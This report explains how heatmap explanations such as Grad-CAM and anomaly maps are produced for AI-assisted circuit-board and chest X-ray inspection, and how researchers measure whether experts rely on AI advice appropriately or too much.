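# Heatmap explanations in expert inspection: appropriate reliance or over-reliance

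## Visual inspection with AI advice, and how heatmaps are made

Visual inspection means examining an object, or an image of it, for signs that something is wrong. Factories use it to keep faulty products from reaching customers, and much of medicine depends on it, from reading X-rays to checking tissue slides. This report uses "inspection task" more narrowly, to mean a task in which a person looks at an image and decides whether a defect or sign of disease is present, or what kind it is.

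Inspectors now often get advice from software, usually a neural network. This is a program whose many numerical settings engineers have adjusted until its outputs fit a set of example images. A system that supplies only a verdict or a number is score-only AI, which many papers call black-box AI because the inspector cannot see how it produced the output. Some systems add a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that contributed most to the output.

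A heatmap overlay is meant to show experts what an AI's output is based on, so that they notice when it has little basis and overrule it. But a bright patch over a healthy lung could also make a wrong output more convincing. Experiments have found support for both possibilities. Interpreting them requires some knowledge of what the AI shows the expert and how the heatmap's colours are produced.

### Two inspection tasks

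*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) compares AI advice with and without heatmaps in two inspection tasks. In the first, workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, look at a photograph of a printed circuit board next to a reference image of a faultless one. They have about ten seconds to approve or reject the board, which may have a component that is missing, faulty, of the wrong type or mounted the wrong way round. In the second, radiologists in the United States decide whether a chest X-ray shows at least one lung lesion (a nodule or a larger mass). Such lesions are often small and easy to overlook.

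In both tasks, the AI gives a score from 0 to 100, where a low score means a likely defect or lesion. The instructions set the threshold at 90. A score below 90 means the AI's verdict is "defective" or "lesion", and a score of 90 or above means "faultless" or "no lesion". The threshold is a choice, and raising it catches more faulty cases but also flags more sound ones.

The score is not a probability, although it looks like one. For the X-rays, the network's raw output was the probability of a lesion. Senoner and colleagues describe in their preprint's supplement how they inverted this output, found the cutoff that worked best on a separate set of images, and rescaled the values on either side so that the cutoff became 90. A radiologist who took a score of 80 to mean a one-in-five chance of a lesion would be misreading it. For the circuit boards, the score measures how closely the photograph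 resembles photographs of faultless boards.

### Misses, false alarms and balanced accuracy

An AI that sorts cases into faulty and sound can make two kinds of error. A miss is a faulty case that it passes as sound, and a false alarm is a sound case that it flags as faulty. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that it flags, specificity is the share of sound cases that it passes, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two. The two AIs in the study by Senoner and colleagues are a convenient example because they made exactly the same number of errors of each kind.

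| | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty images | 28 | 7 |
| Misses | 2 | 2 |
| Sound images | 172 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 26/28 = 92.9% | 5/7 = 71.4% |
| Specificity | 169/172 = 98.3% | 40/43 = 93.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 82.2% |

Missing two of 28 defective boards is a miss rate of 7%, while missing two of seven X-rays with lesions is a miss rate of 29%. Plain accuracy, the share of all images judged correctly, obscures how serious the X-ray misses are, because it is still 90% for the X-rays, compared with 97.5% for the boards. In both sets 86% of the images are sound, so a program that approved every image would have 86% plain accuracy without finding a single fault. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

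With only seven lesions in the X-ray set, one more or one fewer detection shifts sensitivity by 14 percentage points, so the 71.4% is a rough figure. The counts also show what an alert is worth to the person who receives it. The AI flagged 29 boards, of which 26 were defective, and eight X-rays, of which five showed a lesion. The radiologists therefore faced a false alarm in three alerts out of eight. (Readers who go to the paper itself should know that it counts faultless images as the "positive" ones, so its "true negative rate" is what most medical papers, and the table above, call sensitivity.)

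### Grad-CAM, step by step

The heatmaps on the X-rays came from gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), a method for convolutional networks that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers, each of which slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to edges and textures, and those in later layers respond to larger structures. The network then combines the last feature maps into one score for each class, such as "lung lesion".

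Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which still have a spatial layout and already respond to complex content. Call the score for class *c* $y^c$, and the value of feature map *k* in row *i* and column *j* $A^k_{ij}$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the amount by which the score would change if that one value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all *Z* cells of a feature map gives the map a single weight:

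$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that activity in this feature map pushes the score for the class up, and a negative weight that it pushes the score down. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with every negative result set to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

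Suppose a network has two feature maps, each two by two cells. The four gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are −0.5, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, so its weight is −0.3.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
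| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 0.5 × 0 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The overlay would highlight the top left but not the bottom left, even though the second feature map was strongly active at the bottom left and lowered the score for a lesion there. Once the negative values are removed, a cell with evidence against the lesion looks the same as an empty one. Selvaraju and colleagues removed them deliberately because they wanted only the features that raise the score of the class in question. They also found that without this step the maps sometimes covered more than the object and localised it less well.

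The resulting heatmap is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about half a percent of the image. Software enlarges this grid to the size of the image and smooths it, so Grad-CAM overlays are soft blobs that do not trace the edges of a lesion. Each heatmap is also specific to one class. The X-ray network had ten outputs, including lung lesion and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the same X-ray can produce a different heatmap for each because the gradients start from a different score.

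### Anomaly maps and integrated gradients

The circuit-board AI worked differently, by comparing each new photograph with photographs of faultless boards. Senoner and colleagues gave it 200 extra photographs for this purpose, fifty for each of four board types, and none of defective boards. The software measured similarity with the structural similarity index, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The index compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small areas of the images. Adding up raw differences pixel by pixel would give every pixel equal weight and miss what makes two images alike in content. The workers saw the similarity as a quality score, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

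The anomaly map comes from the same comparison. Each pixel gets a value for how much it differs from the faultless images. The map shows normal pixels in blue and deviating ones in yellow, orange or red. If a capacitor is missing, the map highlights the bare patch of board where it should be. For other anomaly detectors, engineers train a network to redraw faultless images. The map then marks where the redrawn version differs from the photograph, which reveals defects because the network has never learnt to draw them.

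An anomaly map can mark a fault that has never occurred before, because nobody has to list the possible defects in advance. But it marks any deviation, including harmless ones. Senoner and colleagues name dust and changed lighting as sources of wrong AI outputs in the factory. An anomaly map is more simply related to its score than a Grad-CAM heatmap is, because the map and the score both measure how far the photograph departs from the norm. It also suits the worker's job, which is to find departures from a reference image. Given these differences, results from one kind of map may not apply to the other.

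A third method, integrated gradients, assigns a value to every pixel of the input. It starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$ that represents the absence of any feature, often plain black, and fades in the real image $x$ in small steps. At each step it records how sensitive the score $S$ is to each pixel. It then averages these sensitivities and multiplies them by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value:

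$$E(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, dt$$

The averaging deals with saturation. When a network's score is already close to its maximum, small changes to the finished image hardly affect it, so the gradient there would understate pixels that mattered on the way from the baseline. The values of all pixels add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline, a property that Grad-CAM lacks. However, because of the multiplication, a black baseline gives every black pixel in the image a value of zero in any network, so the image's own light and dark areas show through in the map.

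*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies from industry and medicine, concluded that no method is best everywhere. It found that gradient-based methods are fast enough for near real-time use but locate regions only coarsely, while methods that repeatedly alter the image and measure how the output changes give finer detail but need more computation.

### What the colours leave out

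A heatmap shows where the network picked something up, but not what it picked up. A red patch on the upper right lung could be a nodule, two blood vessels that happen to cross, or a speck on the detector. The heatmap also doesn't show why the content of the patch counted towards a lesion. Selvaraju and colleagues noted this limitation in their own method, Grad-CAM. It finds the cat in a photograph, but the coarse map doesn't make clear why the network's output was "tiger cat" and not some other cat.

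A heatmap also doesn't show how certain the output is. Before display, software commonly rescales the map so that its largest value gets the hottest colour. In the worked example, the values 2.0, 0.4, 0 and 0.2 become 1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1. If the original values were all ten times smaller, the displayed map would be identical. Designers who want to show experts how certain an output is have to compute that separately. Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026) did so in *TrustNet* for a network that detects strokes on CT scans. They ran the network repeatedly on the same scan with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They then used this measure alongside Grad-CAM to select scans for expert review.

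### Two ways for a heatmap to be good

Faithfulness is how accurately a heatmap reflects what the AI computed. Localisation is how well the highlighted region matches the true defect or lesion. People confuse the two because they coincide when the AI relies on the defect or lesion itself. But suppose a network has learnt to treat the lettering in the corner of an X-ray as a sign of disease, because one hospital with many sick patients used a particular style of label. A faithful heatmap would mark the lettering and miss the lesion. A heatmap that marked the lesion would have perfect localisation, but the radiologist couldn't tell from it that the network was relying on the lettering.

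Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published the best-known test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map which explains a network must change when the network changes. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until all the settings were random. At each stage they compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In a second test they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. If a heatmap looked the same for such a network and for a properly trained one, it could not be explaining the relation between images and labels.

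Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM also failed. It multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get sharper pictures, and Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed it as a way to combine the strengths of both. Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing methods' maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that draws outlines without using a trained network.

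Integrated gradients fell in between, which matters for anyone who judges heatmaps by eye. The signs of the values lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the maps looked almost the same, and the shape of the bird in the test picture remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. This happened because the method multiplies by the input, which carries the bird's shape from the photograph into the map.

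Later work has made the 2018 failures somewhat less clear-cut. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test whose designers argued that the original results depend on the kind of images used. When they combined images to include several objects or parts of objects, guided backpropagation passed. Grad-CAM's pass is also limited evidence, because the tests can detect a map that ignores the network but can't show that a map that does respond to the network describes it well.

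### How well heatmaps find the lesion

The reference point for localisation on chest X-rays is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of X-rays, and their outlines served as the truth. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The team compared seven heatmap methods with this human benchmark, using two measures. Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share, divided by the area that either of them covers. For example, two regions of ten cells each that share five cells have a value of 5/15, or 0.33. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is the share of heatmaps whose hottest point lies inside the true outline.

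Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 preprint, Grad-CAM's overlap with the truth was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (24.0% in the journal version), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Results varied widely by finding. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or occurred several times in one image, as one would expect from a method that begins with a coarse grid.

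Senoner and colleagues took their X-ray network from this benchmark and their X-rays from the same collection. They justified Grad-CAM by its state-of-the-art localisation on the benchmark, which is correct when it is compared with other heatmap methods. But in the task described above, they asked radiologists to use it on lung lesions, the finding for which it trailed human experts the most.

Newer figures are higher, but they come from CT images, which are easier because they show a slice through the body without the ribs and heart laid over the lung. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps for 912 CT images had a mean intersection over union of 0.72 with lesions that radiologists had outlined, and that the hottest point fell inside the lesion 91% of the time. The network and lesions also differ from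 those in the earlier work, so the higher figures are not evidence that heatmaps have improved. The maps also had the same weakness as before, as the lesions they missed or barely marked were typically under three millimetres across or low in contrast.

### Right verdicts with wrong maps, and the reverse

Saporta and colleagues scored localisation only on X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding, so every poor map in their benchmark accompanied a correct verdict. The starkest case is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected these very well, with an AUROC of 0.969 (a measure of how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the hottest point of the map lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the network used something other than the device, or relied on the device and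 Grad-CAM misreported it. Saporta and colleagues make the same point about poor localisation in general. In either case, an expert who rejected the verdict because of the map would have been wrong.

The problem also appears in other data, though it is milder. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 classifier for chest X-rays, all for images that the network had classified correctly. They found that 95% of the heatmaps matched the expected region fully or in part, but 9% showed the network using image artefacts.

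The opposite combination, a wrong verdict with a reasonable-looking heatmap, is harder to count, because when there is no lesion, there is no outline to compare the map with. Such maps are still easy to produce, since Grad-CAM marks whatever raised the score, even in a false alarm. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 study of tuberculosis screening, shows heatmaps for five X-rays that its network wrongly called abnormal. Each X-ray has two heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from an unrelated method called XRAI. The two methods generally highlighted similar regions, in false alarms as well as in correct detections.

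Heatmap methods can therefore agree even when the AI is wrong. Senoner and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM maps with those from two other techniques on the eight X-rays that their AI had flagged, and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. This is decent evidence that the choice of technique made little difference to what the radiologists saw, but three of those eight X-rays showed no lesion. In a factory, a faithful and precise map can also accompany a false alarm. If a speck of dust on a sound board differs from the faultless images, the anomaly map marks exactly that speck and the board's score drops. The worker can look at the marked spot and recognise dust, but a radiologist will find it harder to judge a faint shadow under a red blob.

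## What counts as appropriate reliance and as over-reliance

Most researchers would call it appropriate reliance when a worker recognises the speck of dust and approves the board despite the AI's wrong verdict. They would call it over-reliance when a radiologist reports the faint shadow as a lesion because the AI wrongly flagged it. These labels can be hard to apply because an expert can agree with an AI without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it.

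### Trust, reliance and automation bias

The distinction between trusting a machine and relying on it comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and process control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged. Trust guides reliance, but an operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

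Reliance can go wrong in two directions, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse. Misuse occurred on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills fell into disuse when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See's remedy is calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the automation can do.

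People also rely on advisers they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from an AI. About half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI most, which is the text equivalent of a heatmap. Average trust was almost the same with and without highlighting (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale). But people who saw the highlighting corrected 39% of their wrong answers after right advice, compared with 30% in the other group. That difference is borderline (p = 0.05), but asking only about trust would have missed it even if people reported their trust accurately.

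Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence that one has or could get, which makes it a possible cause of over-reliance rather than over-reliance itself. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) name it alongside complacency as a reason why users who believe a system is superior accept too much of its advice. Over-reliance can also occur without the bias, as when a radiologist accepts a wrong verdict because the X-ray is ambiguous. A radiologist who approves every verdict without reading it shows the bias even on days when the AI makes no mistakes and her results look perfect.

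### Four outcomes, and the problem of coincidence

The simplest way to score reliance is to compare the AI's verdict with the truth and with the user's final decision. The table shows this comparison for a hypothetical radiologist who reads 100 X-rays with an AI that is right about 80 of them.

| | Final decision agrees with the AI | Final decision differs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | Appropriate reliance, by following: 72 | Under-reliance: 8 |
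| AI wrong (20 cases) | Over-reliance: 11 | Appropriate reliance, by overruling: 9 |

Her following rate is 72/80, or 90%, and her overruling rate is 9/20, or 45%. Both rates are needed to describe her, because someone who accepts everything has a perfect following rate and someone who rejects everything has a perfect overruling rate. Many researchers also report cruder figures, such as the agreement fraction, which is how often users agree with the AI. Raees and Papangelis found eight studies that reported it. For this radiologist it is 83%, which combines 72 good decisions with 11 bad ones.

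The radiologist can also agree with the AI by coincidence. If she never looked at its output, she would still agree with it whenever both read the image correctly or made the same mistake. Her "following rate" would be her accuracy on the images the AI gets right, and her "overruling rate" would be her accuracy on the images it gets wrong. If the images the AI gets wrong are also hard for people, her overruling rate would be low, and she would appear to over-rely on the AI even though she had ignored it.

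### Measuring reliance from a first answer

Schemmer and colleagues deal with coincidence by asking for an answer before the advice. The user examines the case, decides, sees the AI's output, and then keeps or changes the decision. Cases in which the first answer already matches the advice drop out of the calculation, since nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on herself. Two measures describe the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initially wrong answers that the user corrects after right advice:

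$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of initially right answers that the user keeps against wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the radiologist in the table had answered before seeing the AI's advice, and had been right on 64 of the 80 images that the AI got right and on 12 of the 20 that it got wrong. After seeing the advice, she corrected eight of her 16 mistakes in the first group, so her RAIR is 50%. In the second group she kept nine of her 12 right answers, so her RSR is 75%. She gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only three of the 11 cases of over-reliance. In the other eight, she had made the same mistake before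 she saw the advice.

If a study doesn't record the inspector's answer before showing the advice, a researcher can see that 72 final decisions matched correct advice, but not that 64 were right from the start and the advice corrected the other eight. A colleague who was right on 72 of these images unaided and never changed an answer would have the same following rate of 90%, but an RAIR of zero. Studies that show the advice from the outset can therefore report only following and overruling rates.

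These rates are still useful for comparing two displays. If researchers randomly assign experts to AI with a heatmap or to score-only AI, coincidental agreement should be about equal in the two groups, so a difference in following rates reflects the display. That difference will be smaller than the change in RAIR, though. Experts who are right unaided on 80% of the images that the AI gets right can improve only on the other 20%, so a ten-point rise in RAIR raises their following rate by two points.

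Asking for a first answer changes the task, because someone who has committed to an answer may stick to it. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment, though they also cite earlier research in which a first answer seemed to reduce over-reliance. The procedure can also be impractical at work, for example when a circuit-board inspector has ten seconds per board. It has nevertheless become standard in research on appropriate reliance, where 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it.

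Schemmer and colleagues apply a stricter standard, calling reliance "appropriate" only when the person with the AI does better than either would alone. The radiologist narrowly meets it, with 81 right decisions after the advice, compared with 76 before it and 80 for the AI. Their formula compares the AI's wrong verdicts that she resisted (nine) with the right ones she resisted (eight), which establishes only that she beats the AI. To do better than she did alone, she must also change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which she does by eight to three. In the hotel-review experiment, participants without highlighting met only the first of these conditions. With advice they reached 53.9%, which was better than the AI, which was right on half of the selected reviews, but no better than the 55.5% they had managed on their own.

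### Hard cases

The radiologist who reaches the AI's wrong answer independently has over-relied according to the table, but not relied on the AI at all according to the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. The measures seem right if the question is what caused the error, but leaving these cases out hides a possible harm. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less. A radiologist who was unsure of her first reading might have looked again if the AI hadn't confirmed it.

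An expert can also accept wrong advice for good reasons. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI in one of the rare cases where it is wrong. This is over-reliance if judged by the outcome, although nobody would advise the person to act differently next time. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the user follows the AI when, and only when, it can be expected to do better than the user.

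People can base that expectation on the AI's general record, the case at hand and the kind of verdict. In the X-ray set of Senoner and colleagues, three of the AI's eight alerts were false, but only two of its 42 clearances were wrong. A radiologist who knew this would have more reason to doubt an alert than a clearance. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to spot, from random errors, which have no pattern to learn. When the AI makes random errors, people cannot get perfect scores on both of their measures.

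The definition that grades the expert's strategy is fairer to the individual expert but hard to apply. A researcher would have to know how likely the expert and the AI each were to be right about a given image, but experiments usually provide only the correct answer. Scoring by outcome is defensible when two groups judge the same images, since both groups then face the same undetectable errors.

A worker can also be right by luck when he rejects a verdict. Suppose a factory worker rejects every fifth AI verdict without looking at the board. If the verdict was right, he has under-relied. If it was wrong, his rejection counts as appropriate reliance, although he did the same thing both times. His lack of judgment shows in his rates over many boards. He follows 80% of right verdicts and overrules 20% of wrong ones, and these add up to 100%, as they must for anyone whose acceptance is unrelated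 to whether the AI is right.

The same check applies to explanations. If a heatmap makes experts more likely to accept any verdict, right or wrong, their following rate rises by as much as their overruling rate falls, and they are no better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations in words. These explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain in appropriate reliance as a sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

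Even a count of errors can mislead. Suppose an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a user follows it in 60 of those 70 and overrules it in nine of the 30 where it is wrong. She accepts wrong advice 21 times and rejects correct advice ten times, so over-reliance looks like her main problem. Yet she makes 69 correct decisions, one fewer than if she had accepted all the advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this kind of contradiction to argue for a different definition. They measure reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. A person who follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker over-relies. Someone who follows it as often, but in the wrong cases, is failing to distinguish good AI advice from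 bad, and telling her to trust the AI less wouldn't help. This definition is also hard to apply in practice, because researchers have to estimate what the ideal decision-maker would do.

### The trade-off and its break-even point

A heatmap that makes experts more willing to accept the AI's verdicts will help them when it is right and harm them when it is wrong. Which effect is larger overall depends on how often the AI errs. Let *e* be the share of cases in which it is wrong, *F* the following rate with score-only AI, and *O* the overruling rate. In a task with two possible answers, overruling a wrong verdict always gives the right answer, so accuracy is

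$$A = (1-e)F + eO$$

Now suppose the heatmap raises the following rate by *g* and lowers the overruling rate by *h*. Replacing *F* with *F* + *g* and *O* with *O* − *h*, and subtracting the old accuracy from the new, leaves

$$\Delta A = (1-e)g - eh$$

The change is positive as long as *g* is greater than *e*(*g* + *h*), which puts the break-even error rate at

$$e^* = \frac{g}{g+h}$$

At the rates in the table, radiologists follow 90% of right verdicts and overrule 45% of wrong ones. With an invented heatmap, they follow 92% and overrule 39%, so *g* is two points, *h* is six points, and the break-even error rate is 2/8, or 25%.

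| AI's error rate | Gain on right verdicts | Loss on wrong verdicts | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 | +1.2 points |
| 25% | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.50 × 6 = 3.0 | −2.0 points |

In the first row, the radiologists' accuracy rises from 85.5% to 86.7%, but they also accept more of the AI's wrong verdicts (61%, up from 55%). Accuracy and over-reliance can therefore increase together. This happens easily with a reasonably good AI because its right verdicts outnumber its wrong ones, here by nine to one. A rise in accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap helps experts catch the AI's mistakes.

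Real explanations can raise RAIR while lowering RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included example cases gave a higher RAIR than explanations that only marked features, by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9%. They also gave a lower RSR than no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. These intervals are too wide to calculate a useful break-even point from, and the two comparisons have different baselines.

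The formula needs an extra term when the inspector has to name the kind of defect, because overruling a wrong verdict can then lead to a different wrong answer. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two people who sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Their AI is right 10% of the time, and both can always tell when it is. They rely on it equally well, but are right 82% and 55% of the time with its help.

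### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed tumour usually matters more than an unnecessary follow-up scan. Guo and colleagues allow for this by scoring each decision by its payoff. The break-even calculation can do the same if it keeps faulty and sound cases apart. Let *p* be the share of cases that are faulty, *m* the share of faulty cases that the AI misses, and *f* the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags. If a final miss costs $c_M$ and a final false alarm costs $c_F$, the heatmap saves, per case,

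$$p\,c_M\big[(1-m)g - mh\big] + (1-p)\,c_F\big[(1-f)g - fh\big]$$

With both costs set to 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. For faulty cases, the relevant figure is the AI's miss rate rather than its overall error rate. The X-ray AI of Senoner and colleagues had a miss rate of 29%. The next table scales their set of X-rays up to 10,000 and applies the invented heatmap, with the same *g* and *h* for every kind of verdict.

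| X-rays | Where the AI is right | Where the AI is wrong | Net effect of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a lesion (1,400) | 1,000 flagged: 20 more lesions found | 400 missed: 24 more lesions overlooked | 4 more missed lesions |
| Without a lesion (8,600) | 8,000 cleared: 160 fewer false alarms | 600 flagged: 36 more false alarms | 124 fewer false alarms |

With the heatmap, the radiologists make 120 more right decisions but miss four more lesions. If a missed lesion is more than 31 times as bad as a false alarm (124/4), the heatmap does harm despite the higher accuracy. Balanced accuracy wouldn't expose this harm either, because it also rises, by about 0.6 points. In this set, it counts a miss as about six times as bad as a false alarm. If the AI had missed one of the seven lesions in the original set instead of two, the same heatmap would have led to fewer missed lesions.

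These calculations assume that *g* and *h* stay the same when the AI's error rate changes. That may not hold, because people who notice that an AI is often wrong may trust it less, and in the hotel-review experiment participants with less trust had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR. The assumption matters because experimenters often show more errors than users would meet in practice. Schemmer and colleagues chose their reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, although its normal error rate was 14%. The invented heatmap would lower accuracy by 2.0 points in such a test and raise it by 0.9 points at the normal rate, but only if users behaved the same way in both settings. Testing at the normal error rate avoids the assumption but takes many more images. Researchers need 2,000 readings to observe how experts handle 200 wrong verdicts from an AI that errs in 10% of cases.

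## The case that heatmaps let experts check the AI

The invented heatmap in the break-even calculation made radiologists accept more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong. People who favour heatmaps in inspection tasks argue that real ones do better, because an expert who can see the grounds for a verdict will follow more of the right verdicts and overrule more of the wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues tested this argument in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024. Their study is the most direct evidence for it, because practising experts used real heatmaps and the comparison group had the same AI without them.

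### How the check should work

Senoner and Feuerriegel (2023) argue in *Augmented intelligence* that experts cannot compare an opaque recommendation with their own knowledge, which makes its errors hard to find and correct. A heatmap gives them something to compare. For example, a worker can look at the marked spot on a flagged board and find only a speck of dust. This works if the heatmap marks what the AI relied on, the expert can judge that spot, and she has the time and a reason to look.

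Heatmaps don't always mark what the AI relied on, as tests by Adebayo and colleagues showed. This may not matter much when the verdict is "defective". If the map marks an empty space where a capacitor belongs, the board is defective regardless of what the network computed. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and a map that locates defects well can do that without being faithful to the AI's reasoning. Faithfulness matters when the marked spot looks normal, because either the AI or the map is wrong, and a worker who always blames the AI will sometimes overrule a correct verdict.

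A verdict of "no lesion" is harder to check, because looking at one region can't establish that the rest of the lung is healthy. Blue on a Grad-CAM map means only that the region did not raise the lesion score. An anomaly map of a board partly avoids this problem. It compares every part of the board with faultless boards, so a map that is blue throughout is evidence about the whole board.

An expert's ability to judge the marked spot depends on what she can compare it with. Faultless boards of one type look alike, and the Siemens workers had a photograph of a faultless one on the screen. Healthy lungs differ from patient to patient, which is why Senoner and colleagues repeated only the circuit-board task with lay people. Radiologists have the experience to cope with this variation, but some shadows are ambiguous even to them. A radiologist may then end up relying on the AI's verdict, which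 is what she was trying to check.

Checking also takes time. Senoner and Feuerriegel describe a semiconductor factory where engineers used AI explanations to look for causes of quality problems. The engineers compared the explanations with what they knew about the process and designed experiments to confirm the causes, and quality losses fell by more than half. Inspectors work much faster. In the two experiments, the workers typically took about five seconds per board and the radiologists about ten per X-ray. Neither group earned more for accurate answers. The 35-minute limit allowed about 42 seconds per X-ray, so the radiologists could have looked at each one for about four times as long. A map may even reduce people's effort, as *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) concluded from a study of eye movements.

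Senoner and Feuerriegel also expect explanations such as heatmaps to build trust and so overcome algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust algorithms that give no reasons. More trust would explain why experts follow more of the AI's correct verdicts, but it should also make them overrule fewer wrong ones, whereas checking should make them overrule more. The share of wrong verdicts that experts overrule is therefore the best guide to whether they are checking the AI or trusting it more.

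### The two experiments

Senoner and colleagues preregistered their predictions that people with heatmaps would have higher balanced accuracy than people who saw only the AI's score, find more of the faulty cases, differ less from one another, and follow more of the AI's correct verdicts. They also preregistered a comparison with people who had no AI, but ran it only with lay people because they wanted as many experts as possible in the two groups with AI.

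The prediction that experts with heatmaps will overrule more of the AI's wrong verdicts appears in the paper's introduction but not in its list of registered predictions. The overruling results therefore lack the protection that registration gives against choosing an analysis after seeing the data.

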